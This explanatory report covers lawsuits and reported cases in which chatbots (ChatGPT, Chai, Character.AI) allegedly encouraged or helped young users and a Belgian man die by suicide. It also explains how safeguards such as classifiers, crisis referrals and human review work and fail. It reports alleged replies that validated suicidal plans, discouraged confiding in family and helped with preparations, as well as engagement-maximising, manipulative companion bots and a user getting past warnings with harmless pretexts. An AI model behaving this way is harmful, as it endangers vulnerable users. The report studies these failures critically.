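# Chatbots and suicide: reported cases, failed safeguards, and the comparison with medical assistance in dying

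## What happens when someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts

Anyone who is thinking about suicide, or worried about someone who is, can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom. Find A Helpline, a free international directory, lists local lines elsewhere.

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, whose competitor Anthropic makes Claude. In companion apps such as Character.AI and Chai, the chatbot plays a character, a friend or a partner. Some users tell these programs that they are thinking of ending their lives. Clinicians call such thoughts suicidal ideation, whether or not the person has a plan. Several families in the United States have sued, alleging that a chatbot encouraged or helped a relative to die. OpenAI, the defendant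 in many of these cases, contests the claims.

All of these products run on a large language model, a system that engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model takes in the conversation so far, assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, adds one of the likelier fragments to the end, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Further training makes the model answer people instead of just continuing their text. Benj Edwards, in *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), called the result "a gigantic statistical web of data relationships". Its information about a user is limited to what they have put into the chat and any notes that the product stores from earlier ones. Because the input includes the earlier conversation, a long and dark exchange can make the next reply more likely to be dark too.

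### One message, step by step

Suppose a user who has spent the evening on a job application tells a chatbot that they are tired of being alive. What happens next depends on several safeguards, which vary by company and are meant to stop a harmful reply or bring in help.

One safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that since early 2023 the company has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and to shift into supportive language. A common technique is reinforcement learning, in which a scoring process rewards good answers and the model changes so that similar answers become more likely. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* explains that its scores are based partly on feedback from people and partly on material the company produces about how Claude should behave. So a user who mentions suicidal thoughts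 will probably get a warm reply that takes the remark seriously and mentions a helpline.

Training makes a safe reply more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and OpenAI concedes that the effect can weaken over a long exchange. People also tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, which is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to validate the user even when that does harm. Experts don't always agree on the right reply, which limits how reliably trainers can reward it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations and agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

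The operator, the company that runs the product, adds written instructions in a "system prompt", which the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic uses system prompts to give guidance on sensitive conversations. An operator can rewrite a paragraph of instructions in an afternoon, which is much faster than retraining a model. But the model receives the instructions as text, along with the user's messages, and nothing forces it to follow them. The instructions also vary by product. A companion app may tell its model to stay in character as a devoted partner, and that model could answer the midnight message quite differently.

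A safety classifier is a separate model, often a small one, that scores messages for risk. When Anthropic's classifier detects possible suicidal ideation or a fictional scenario about suicide, a banner with sources of help appears on the screen. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against its safety training, with stronger protection for minors. In September 2025 it also began to route some conversations with signs of acute distress to its "reasoning" models, which it says apply safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Under Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*, its chatbot, Pi, will interrupt a conversation that could encourage suicide.

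Someone has to choose the score at which a classifier acts. A lower threshold catches more oblique remarks, such as "tired of being alive," but also flags more novelists and students writing essays on prevention. OpenAI has acknowledged that some content got through because a classifier underestimated its severity. Warning signs can also be spread across several chats that look harmless individually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy in which a model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited period. In more than 4,000 of OpenAI's own evaluations, these summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but a summary could still be wrong about a person in crisis.

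By now the user has probably seen a crisis referral, a reply or banner that points to a helpline, an emergency service or a trusted person. ChatGPT names 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and Find A Helpline elsewhere. Claude's banner draws on ThroughLine, an organisation that maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. Helpline responders are trained for this situation, and Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* cites studies in which crisis counselling reduced distress. The weak point is that the user has to make the call. A person who has already decided not to talk to anyone may get little from seeing the number repeatedly.

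That leaves human review. In August 2025 OpenAI had a small team reading conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and that team could refer imminent threats to the police. The company was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, and gave users' privacy as the reason. It has since built ways to alert someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the procedure for adults:

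- The user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week.
- If automated monitoring picks up talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation directly.
- Trained reviewers then look at the case. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message with the general reason and no transcript.

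OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, but the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the team reading disturbing ChatGPT messages is tiny and cannot keep up. The feature also does nothing for adults who never switched it on, and the people most determined to keep their thoughts private may well be in that group. Anthropic says that when a concern reaches it from outside its automated detection, for example through a report from another user, its staff assess how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is.

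OpenAI offers safety notifications to parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. Whether the alerts arrive is disputed. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. The institute's parent organisation, the nonprofit Common Sense Media, responded that some of the accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to be active, and that only accounts with weeks of such conversations produced a notification. Both replies appear in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story.

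### How many people

The most widely quoted estimate comes from OpenAI, which estimated on October 27, 2025 that around 0.15 percent of active users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. OpenAI had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure comes to 1.2 million people a week, the number given in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

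This is a rough number. OpenAI called it an initial analysis that might change materially, and warned that rare events are hard to count because small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. To illustrate with made-up error rates, suppose 1,500 of a million users (0.15 percent) really are discussing plans or intent, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake. The raw count of flags would be more than seven times the true number, and only about one flagged user in eight would really be discussing plans or intent. This is also why a company hesitates to send an alert based on a classifier's score alone.

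Some errors also lower the figure, because people who only hint at their intentions or hide them aren't counted. The figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT makes its users more or less suicidal. That would require a comparison with similar people who don't use it.

Surveys have looked more broadly at who turns to chatbots for emotional help. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that about 13 percent had used a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous (*JAMA Network Open*, November 2025). More than nine in ten of those users rated the advice as helpful, though these ratings are weak evidence that the advice was good. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance for the industry, estimates that millions of people rely on chatbots as their main or only mental health support. Many of them have no diagnosis or have never been in treatment.

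### Why people confide in a chatbot

Some of the reasons people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts are practical. A chatbot costs little or nothing, has no waiting list and answers at any hour. Other reasons concern how a human listener might react. A friend may be frightened, a parent may start watching them closely, and a therapist may in some circumstances have to break confidentiality. Telling a chatbot has, or seems to have, none of these consequences.

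Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, told her parents in the fall of 2024 about poor sleep and anxiety, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), published after her death, reports that she told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She was able to tell ChatGPT because the conversation was private, but for the same reason nobody who could have acted knew about her suicidal thoughts.

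Other users say that a chatbot kept them alive. The best-known evidence is a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, which Maples and colleagues published in *npj Mental Health Research* in 2024. Thirty of them, about 3 percent, said without being asked directly that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Such reports deserve to be taken seriously, because often only the person involved knows what helped. But the study had no comparison group, its participants had chosen to use the app, and it could not include users who had died by suicide. It therefore can't establish whether chatbots save lives on balance, or how many.

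### Information, counselling and assistance

Public argument about these conversations often runs together four activities that law and medicine keep apart.

Giving information means stating facts, such as what depression is or how a helpline works, without advising the person what to do. Therapeutic counselling is help through conversation, given to someone in distress by a trained professional who has duties towards them. Anthropic states that Claude is no substitute for it. Counselling suicide is a criminal law term for advising or urging a person to die by suicide. Assisted dying is the general name for lawful schemes in which a clinician ends an eligible person's life, or supplies the means, at that person's request and after set checks. Canada calls its scheme medical assistance in dying (MAID).

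In a single chat, a chatbot can begin by giving information, come to sound like a therapist and, if the allegations in some of the lawsuits are right, end by encouraging suicide. Each part of the chat has to be labeled according to what the user and the chatbot wrote, which requires the transcript.

### What a complaint is

Much of what the public knows about the transcripts comes from complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits. In a complaint, the plaintiff sets out what allegedly happened and what the court should do about it. The plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote, and they file before any judge or jury has weighed the evidence. If the defendant asks for an early dismissal, an American judge generally assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. A ruling that lets the case proceed therefore doesn't establish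 that the events happened as alleged. OpenAI has reported that a California court grouped a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding, a case management step that doesn't establish the allegations either.

The defendant's answer is also one side's account. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI objected that their complaint quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It then filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders could not check the family's selection or the company's objection to it.

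A full transcript would show what the chatbot wrote but would not settle causation, because a court must also judge what would have happened without the chatbot. Suicide seldom has a single cause, and people already at high risk are more likely to raise the subject with a chatbot, so such conversations would precede some deaths even if they had no effect. OpenAI's filing in the Raine case points to his mental health and life circumstances. But an earlier illness does not rule out the chatbot as a contributing cause, because a bad reply may be decisive for someone who is already vulnerable.

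## Two teenagers and ChatGPT: Adam Raine and Mathias Habib

Adam Raine lived in Orange County, California, the third of four children. He played basketball, read avidly and was considering a career in medicine, according to Tech Justice Law (2025), a legal advocacy group that publicised his parents' lawsuit. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his devices and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. On August 26 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes the case as the first of its kind against the company.

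The most detailed public account of the conversations is the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025. It quotes Adam's messages and ChatGPT's replies at length. The descriptions of those replies below are the family's allegations, and OpenAI disputes the picture that the extracts give.

### From homework to suicidal thoughts

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He asked about geometry, chemical formulas, Spanish verbs and the Hundred Years' War, and in October he used it to study California's driving rules. He also asked whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medicine.

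Later that fall, Adam started to write about himself. He asked why he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad, and mentioned that his dog and his grandmother had recently died. Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more, but did not suggest seeing a mental health professional. When Adam asked what to call his view that life has no meaning, ChatGPT named absurdism and existential nihilism, and added that people can still choose how to live. It asked what mattered to him, and he answered that he lived for his family.

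In December he wrote to ChatGPT that when his anxiety was bad, it calmed him to know that suicide was possible. It replied that he wasn't alone and that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". A therapist might say something similar, but would then ask how often he had such thoughts and whether he had a plan. His family complains that ChatGPT offered this comfort without encouraging him to get professional help.

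The parents allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT also supplied detailed information about ways to die. Fortune (2025) reported that it sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. Some of its replies from these months seem appropriate, though. On March 10 Adam asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal, and it replied that he was describing suicidal ideation. When he said that he had come close to an attempt many times, it told him that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to".

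### March and April 2025

Between March 22 and April 4, according to Edelson PC, Adam told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts. After the second, he asked whether anyone would notice an injury, and ChatGPT suggested how to hide it. He later wrote that he had tried to let his mother see the mark, but she had said nothing. ChatGPT treated her silence as proof that she couldn't see his pain, and added, "You're not invisible to me." A friend might have told him that she probably didn't know what the mark was.

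On March 27 Adam reported a third attempt. ChatGPT warned him that he could be in serious danger and suggested medical attention. A few hours later he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, and ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to leave it out. This may be the most damaging exchange in the complaint, because Adam had just described a way his family might have stepped in.

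The parents allege that in April ChatGPT discussed his plans admiringly, told him he didn't owe anyone his survival, and offered to help him write a letter to his parents. On his last night, they allege, it helped him take alcohol without waking them, then answered practical questions about his preparations.

### The lawsuit and its numbers

The parents allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger, and that the company was negligent on both counts. They also claim wrongful death and unfair business practices. They want damages and a court order requiring changes to the product. The Los Angeles Times (2025) lists mandatory age checks, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm.

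A central allegation is that OpenAI's own software detected the danger and nothing happened. The complaint gives these counts for Adam's conversations:

- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.
- OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. It scored 181 of them above 50 percent confidence and 23 above 90 percent.
- The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

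The original complaint of August 2025 had the same totals, as Tech Policy Press showed in its breakdown of the suit.

The first of these comparisons is weaker than it looks because ChatGPT writes long replies, and a reply that names the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline adds to the count just as a harmful one does. The ratio also depends on which words the analyst counts and over what period. i24NEWS's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT played role in teen’s sucide* describes an analysis of chats that the family's lawyers gave to The Washington Post. In that analysis, ChatGPT used such terms 20 times as often as Adam did, and he spent five hours a day on it in March. The complaint's figures are six times and 3.7 hours.

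The flags are better evidence, but the rise in their number also needs careful interpretation. Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, according to Edelson PC, so the share of his messages that were flagged may hardly have changed. Even so, 20 flags a week is a lot for one account. His parents say that ChatGPT's memory feature had also stored his age. The last photograph Adam sent, which showed his preparations, scored zero percent for self-harm risk. This suggests that the image detector worked badly, but it doesn't explain why months of earlier flags led to nothing.

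Adam's parents say OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and once refused to make Adam a picture of a famous person. But in that reply ChatGPT declined one request and invited him to make another, which shows that it could refuse a request but doesn't establish that it could end a conversation. A refusal would still have been better than some of the answers he allegedly received.

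In the October amendment, the family added an allegation that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules on self-harm in May 2024, just before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and again in February 2025. The older guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. Edelson PC reads this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, which is broader than the quoted words. The newer guidelines instructed ChatGPT to make users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation", but also to offer crisis resources and not to encourage self-harm.

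### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

In OpenAI's brief first public response, a spokesperson said the company was saddened by Adam's death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). On the day of the lawsuit, the company also published the post in which it conceded that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

In its formal answer to the court on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that it was to blame. It said a full reading of the chat history shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of OpenAI's main grounds: that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that Adam had told ChatGPT he had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts,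 for several years before he used it.

According to the filing, Adam said he had found detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform and a website. He also said he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. The filing also stated that he got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, and that he broke the terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

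The family had already answered much of this in their October complaint. Edelson PC argues that any referrals to help had little force because ChatGPT's instructions kept it talking, and that it often gave no warning at all, even in a first exchange. The firm alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested a harmless reason for asking to Adam, while acknowledging that he might be asking for himself. It calls OpenAI's explanation about long conversations a "distraction" from the decision to loosen the rules. On misuse, the family's whole case is that ChatGPT "was functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever Adam told it.

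OpenAI's argument from its terms of use looks like its weakest. Mostly suicidal people will break a rule against using a chatbot for suicide, and a company that trains its model to respond to them obviously expects to have them as users. American product liability law generally requires manufacturers to allow for misuse they can foresee. Whether that law covers ChatGPT at all is a separate dispute.

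### Comparing the two accounts

OpenAI and Adam's parents contradict each other less than their language suggests. OpenAI counts the times ChatGPT told Adam to seek help, while his parents quote other responses, so both can be right. According to the family's complaint, ChatGPT suggested medical attention on March 27, then within hours advised Adam against confiding in his mother. In another exchange, it first resisted a question and gave crisis resources, then answered once Adam had offered a harmless reason. The German broadcaster DW found the same mixture of responses in the published parts of the chats.

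The figure of "more than 100" referrals is hard to interpret without knowing how many messages called for one. By the family's figures, the system flagged 377 messages. If each of 100 referrals had followed a different flagged message, about 277 would still have had none. The true gap could be larger, because some referrals may have followed messages that the system never flagged, or smaller, because OpenAI's count is above 100 and one referral can cover several messages sent close together. The total also doesn't show how urgent the referrals were, since it would count a helpline number at the end of an answer containing dangerous information the same as a refusal that urged the user to call now.

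Someone with access to the full logs could go through every message about suicide in order and record whether ChatGPT refused, gave a referral, supplied information or discouraged Adam from telling someone. This would show whether the harmful replies were rare lapses among many good ones or a regular pattern, and whether they became more common over the months. The logs would also show whether Adam or ChatGPT first suggested the harmless reasons.

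The logs would also supply missing context. The complaint's main account of the last exchange stops before a line in which ChatGPT asked Adam to talk before he did anything final. That line appears more than sixty paragraphs later, where Edelson PC presents it as an example of ChatGPT prolonging the conversation. OpenAI could present it as an attempt to slow him down. The complaint also gives two dates for the message that he owed nobody his survival, one five days before his death and one the day before. Neither point defeats the family's case, but both are reasons to read the full logs.

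OpenAI's internal records also matter because they would show whether the flags existed at the time or came from running the moderation software over the chats later, and whether any employee saw them. If no employee did, the company would have collected warnings without a process for using them. That would still be a serious failing, but a different one from knowing about a particular boy and doing nothing.

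The parents' own complaint quotes a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. In his last months he had also lost his place on the basketball team and moved to online schooling after a chronic illness grew worse. It is therefore hard to argue that his suicidal thoughts began with ChatGPT. His parents can argue more strongly that it made those thoughts more dangerous by giving him information and steering him away from people who could have helped. The steep rise in his use fits that argument, but he may also have been getting worse for other reasons and turned to ChatGPT more as he did.

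The evidence about Adam's family is harder to interpret. According to the complaint, he told ChatGPT that only it knew of his attempts, while OpenAI's answer relies on his statements that people had ignored his cries for help. Both could be sincere, since a teenager may feel that he has asked for help when he has only hinted at it, and a parent can easily miss a hint. Chat logs can't show what the people around him saw. OpenAI has sought that kind of evidence from the family, requesting footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of attendees and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the past five years. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the requests "despicable".

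### Mathias Habib

The second case began in Lebanon more than a year later. Mathias Habib, from Rabieh, was the youngest of five siblings and at the top of his class. He painted, took photographs, hiked and played the guitar. He died by suicide on April 22, 2026, aged 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family with the Social Media Victims Law Center, announced the suit against OpenAI on October 16. It was one of three suits the group filed in San Francisco, with allegations ranging from negligence to deliberately encouraging suicide. The lawyers expect all three to join the coordinated California cases.

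Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023, when he was about 12, for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His father, Charbel Habib, said the family had never worried about it. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports the allegation that the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. ChatGPT then allegedly began acting as a philosophy mentor and introduced existential ideas he had not asked about.

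The complaint dates the change to January 2026, according to *تفاصيل دعوى ضد OpenAI.. فى لبنان بعد أن تسبب ChatGPT في وفاة* (2026) in the Egyptian daily Youm7. The conversations covered Nietzsche, Camus, Epicurus, Schopenhauer, nihilism and the meaning of life. The family alleges that ChatGPT described suicide as calm and dignified. At about 2:10 a.m. on March 30, Mathias asked directly whether he should end his life. The family alleges that about six minutes later ChatGPT replied with a phrase they translate as "this is true freedom".

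That last allegation is grave, and a transcript could quickly confirm or refute it. Chatbots usually answer within seconds, so other messages may have come in during the six-minute gap, and the phrase may have been a response to one of them. The wording has also been translated. If ChatGPT did write it as a direct answer to his question, no context would make it acceptable.

On April 22, Mathias told ChatGPT that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and ChatGPT complied, according to the suit. Lebanese security forces examined his devices, and the family waited three months for information.

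Mathias's father, Charbel Habib, said in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, a report by the city's public broadcaster KQED, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in just three sessions. Eudaimonia is the ancient Greek term for a life that goes well, which Aristotle thought people could reach by living virtuously. Any discussion of Aristotle would use the word often, so the count shows only that the subject took up much of the conversation. Habib is troubled by the conclusion Mathias seems to have drawn from this hopeful idea. He said the chats made his son believe that someone with such a character was going to suffer. Mathias had written on the back of one of his paintings, "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN." The sentence shows how much these ideas meant to him, but not whether he got them from ChatGPT, from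 books or from his own thinking.

The family's lawyers stress that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that holds up, OpenAI can't point to earlier risk factors, as it did in the Raine case. But a clean history is only limited evidence that he was well. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist did not know of her suicidal thoughts, and a 15-year-old who has told nobody about his distress will look healthy to the people who investigate later.

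As of early December 2026, no public reply from OpenAI to the allegations about Mathias specifically was known. Focal News reports that in the coordinated cases generally, the company argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability.

### Why philosophy is harder to filter

A request for a suicide method is comparatively easy for a safety classifier to catch because it uses a fairly small vocabulary, and the company can specify what the reply must leave out. Philosophical talk about death is much harder for a classifier to detect. Camus began one of his best-known essays with the question of suicide, and the Stoics discussed when a person might rightly choose to die. A student who asks about either deserves an accurate answer.

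The plaintiffs object, for example, that ChatGPT described ancient figures such as Seneca as dying in "classic Stoic fashion". The emperor Nero ordered Seneca, a Roman philosopher, to take his own life. The phrase could come from a textbook, and whether it is harmful depends on the reader, what he has been reading for the past three months and whether he has begun to apply it to himself. A classifier that scores one message at a time doesn't receive that information.

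If a classifier acts only when a message scores at least 50 percent, it will never act on a long conversation about the Stoics in which each message scores 5 percent. Adding the scores together wouldn't help, because someone writing a dissertation on Seneca would reach the same total. The software would have to track the direction of the conversation and detect when it moved from whether life has meaning to whether this boy's own life did.

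If ChatGPT brought up the dark ideas itself, as the family alleges, a filter on the user's messages would find little, at least at first. OpenAI would have to check the replies and judge from their tone whether a passage describes a philosopher's death or makes it attractive, and careful readers can disagree about that. Blocking the whole subject would be simpler, but it would have cut short the exchange that began with Adam Raine's early question about the meaninglessness of life. ChatGPT pointed out that people can choose how to live, and its answer led him to write about his love for his family.

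None of this explains the last weeks of Mathias's conversations as the suit describes them. A boy who asks whether he should kill himself, or who wants to schedule posts for after his death, is no longer discussing philosophy, and these are the messages a classifier should catch. Youm7 reports the family's claim that OpenAI knew his age. The alleged exchanges took place in March and April 2026, months after OpenAI had begun to route conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. If the transcripts support the family's account, ChatGPT failed on those two occasions in a way that the newer safeguards were supposed to prevent.

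## Companion apps: the Chai and Character.AI cases

Adam Raine and Mathias Habib used ChatGPT, a general assistant that both had relied on for schoolwork. People use companion apps for the company of a character. They choose one with a name, a picture and a way of talking, and return to it to continue a friendship or romance. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) lists characters then available on the app Chai, including "your goth friend" and "possessive girlfriend". Character.AI, whose characters are often celebrities or come from films and games, markets itself as "AI that feels alive", according to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

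The system prompt is mostly what makes a large language model act like a particular character, such as a goth friend, and on both apps users can write the part that describes the character. On Chai they choose the character's first message, give it facts to remember and write a prompt that shapes new conversations. A character written as a possessive girlfriend will probably object when the user wants to log off, and nobody at the company has to approve that beforehand.

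Training can favour replies that keep people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), by Chai's own researchers, Irvine and colleagues, describes one method. The software drafts several replies to each message, a second model estimates how likely each draft is to keep the user in the conversation, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In trials on new users, this made conversations up to 70 percent longer. The score doesn't measure whether the user is better off. A reply that persuades someone to put the phone down and wake a flatmate would tend to score badly because it ends the conversation. Researchers at Harvard Business School found in 2025 that five of the six companion apps they studied, including Chai, responded to users' goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages.

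### Pierre and Eliza

La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be* (2023) revealed an early death linked to such an app, in an interview with a Belgian widow. The newspaper called her Claire and her husband Pierre. He was a health researcher in his thirties with two young children. About two years before his death, he put aside a doctorate and began to read everything he could find on climate change, which Claire described as an obsession. He stopped believing that people could solve the problem, put his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence, and became very religious.

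Six weeks before he died, Pierre started talking to Eliza, the default character on Chai. Claire thought little of it at first. After his death she found the conversations on his computer and phone, and La Libre's reporters read them.

They found that Eliza almost always agreed with Pierre and never contradicted him. When he worried about what would become of his wife and children, Eliza replied that they were dead. It told him that he loved it more than he loved Claire, and that the two of them would live together "as one person, in paradise". Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet. In their last exchange, Eliza asked about his suicidal past and whether he still wanted to join it. In the published part, Eliza did not try to stop him or refer him to crisis support.

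Claire is convinced that without Eliza he would still be alive, and the psychiatrist whom Pierre saw from time to time agrees. Their judgment deserves weight because they knew him, but the logs can't confirm it. Claire also recalled that a year earlier, long before he found Eliza, she had pushed Pierre to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him. His crisis therefore began before he used the chatbot, but the conversations could still have made it worse, since Eliza's replies linked his religious hopes and his faith in AI to his death.

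Belgium has allowed euthanasia since 2002, but Pierre went through none of the steps the law requires. A doctor must establish that the patient has a serious and incurable condition, suffers constantly and unbearably, and has made a voluntary and repeated request. The doctor must also consult at least one other doctor.

Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* notes that Eliza used GPT-J, an open-source alternative to OpenAI's models, and not ChatGPT technology, as La Libre wrote. A small company could use GPT-J for free and train it however it liked. One of Chai's co-founders told Vice that it would be wrong to blame the original developer, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work.

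Chai's fix was to show a helpful text beneath the conversation whenever a user discussed something that might not be safe. The company sent Vice a picture of the feature working, in which a user asks a character called Emiko for its opinion of suicide, and Emiko gives a hotline and calls suicide "pretty bad if you ask me". When Vice's journalists tried the app themselves and explicitly asked for help to die, it still described ways of doing so. A handful of prompts from reporters doesn't show how often the app failed real users, but these requests were about as plain as such requests can be. The added notice had not reliably changed what the model wrote. Three years later, in March 2026, the Australian regulator reported that Chai had not been pointing users to support services even after it detected self-harm in their messages.

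### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, from Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14. He talked mostly to a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in the television series *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide on February 28, 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google.

The public parts of the chats are romantic and sometimes sexual. Under the name "Daenero", Sewell told the character that he sometimes thought about killing himself. In extracts that Kevin Roose published in The New York Times in October 2024, the character replied that he mustn't talk like that, and that it would not let him hurt himself or leave. But Garcia's complaint alleges that when Sewell doubted whether his plan would work, the character wrote that this was no reason not to go through with it. In the final exchange,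 the character asked him to come home to it. He asked what would happen if he came home right now, and it urged him to do so.

Garcia reads those last messages as encouragement to die. They don't mention death, and a queen in a love story might well write them to an absent lover, but Sewell appears to have meant dying when he wrote of coming "home". A person who knew what he had said before would have asked what he meant. The software could have linked the word to suicide only if his earlier messages about it were still in the text the model was processing, and only the company's records could show whether they were.

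Garcia also blames the app for the change in her son over those ten months. He withdrew to his room and left his school basketball team, and a therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The timing fits, but her claim is an inference from the order of events and is open to the same doubt as in Adam Raine's case.

Character.AI expressed its condolences and contested the suit. It also said that Sewell had edited some of the character's replies to make them more explicit, which the app allowed. If so, he wrote some of the lines that appear under the character's name in the chat log. The company made this claim about the sexual messages, not the ones about suicide.

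Google was a defendant because of its ties to Character.AI. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built chatbots at Google, and in 2024 Google hired them back and licensed the company's technology. Garcia argued that Google had helped create the product. Google replied that the companies were separate and that it had never designed or managed the app. A federal judge let the case go forward in May 2025, in a ruling best known for its discussion of chatbots and free speech.

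### Juliana Peralta

Juliana Peralta, from Colorado, was 13 when she died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell. Her parents sued Character.AI and Google in September 2025. Their suit was one of three that families filed against the companies on the same day, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

Juliana confided mainly in Hero, a character from the video game *Omori*. Hero gave her pep talks, and when she raised suicide it told her not to think that way and said they would work through things together. The published extracts do not show it urging her to die. Her parents allege that she repeatedly told Hero she was suicidal and that it never directed her to a helpline or an adult. They also allege that other characters drew her into sexual conversations and that the app cut her off from her family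 and friends. Character.AI would not discuss the lawsuit, but said that it took users' safety seriously and had invested heavily in it.

The full logs would settle the allegation about referrals. The claim that Hero isolated her is harder to establish because it depends on what she would have told her parents without the chatbot. Its sympathetic replies may have comforted her and also made it easier not to confide in them.

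### How the suits ended, and what Character.AI changed

In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, before a jury had heard any of them, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Google and the two founders were parties to the deal, which also covered families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms are secret, and both the families' lawyers and Character.AI declined to comment to Fortune (2026). The settlement doesn't establish whether the allegations are true, and it removed the most likely opportunity for someone independent to read the full chats.

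By then Character.AI had changed its product several times:

- In October 2024, when Garcia sued, it announced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline if they mention self-harm.
- In December 2024 it introduced a separate model for users under 18, with filters on both the user's messages and the replies. It also added a notice after an hour of continuous use and clearer reminders that the characters aren't real people.
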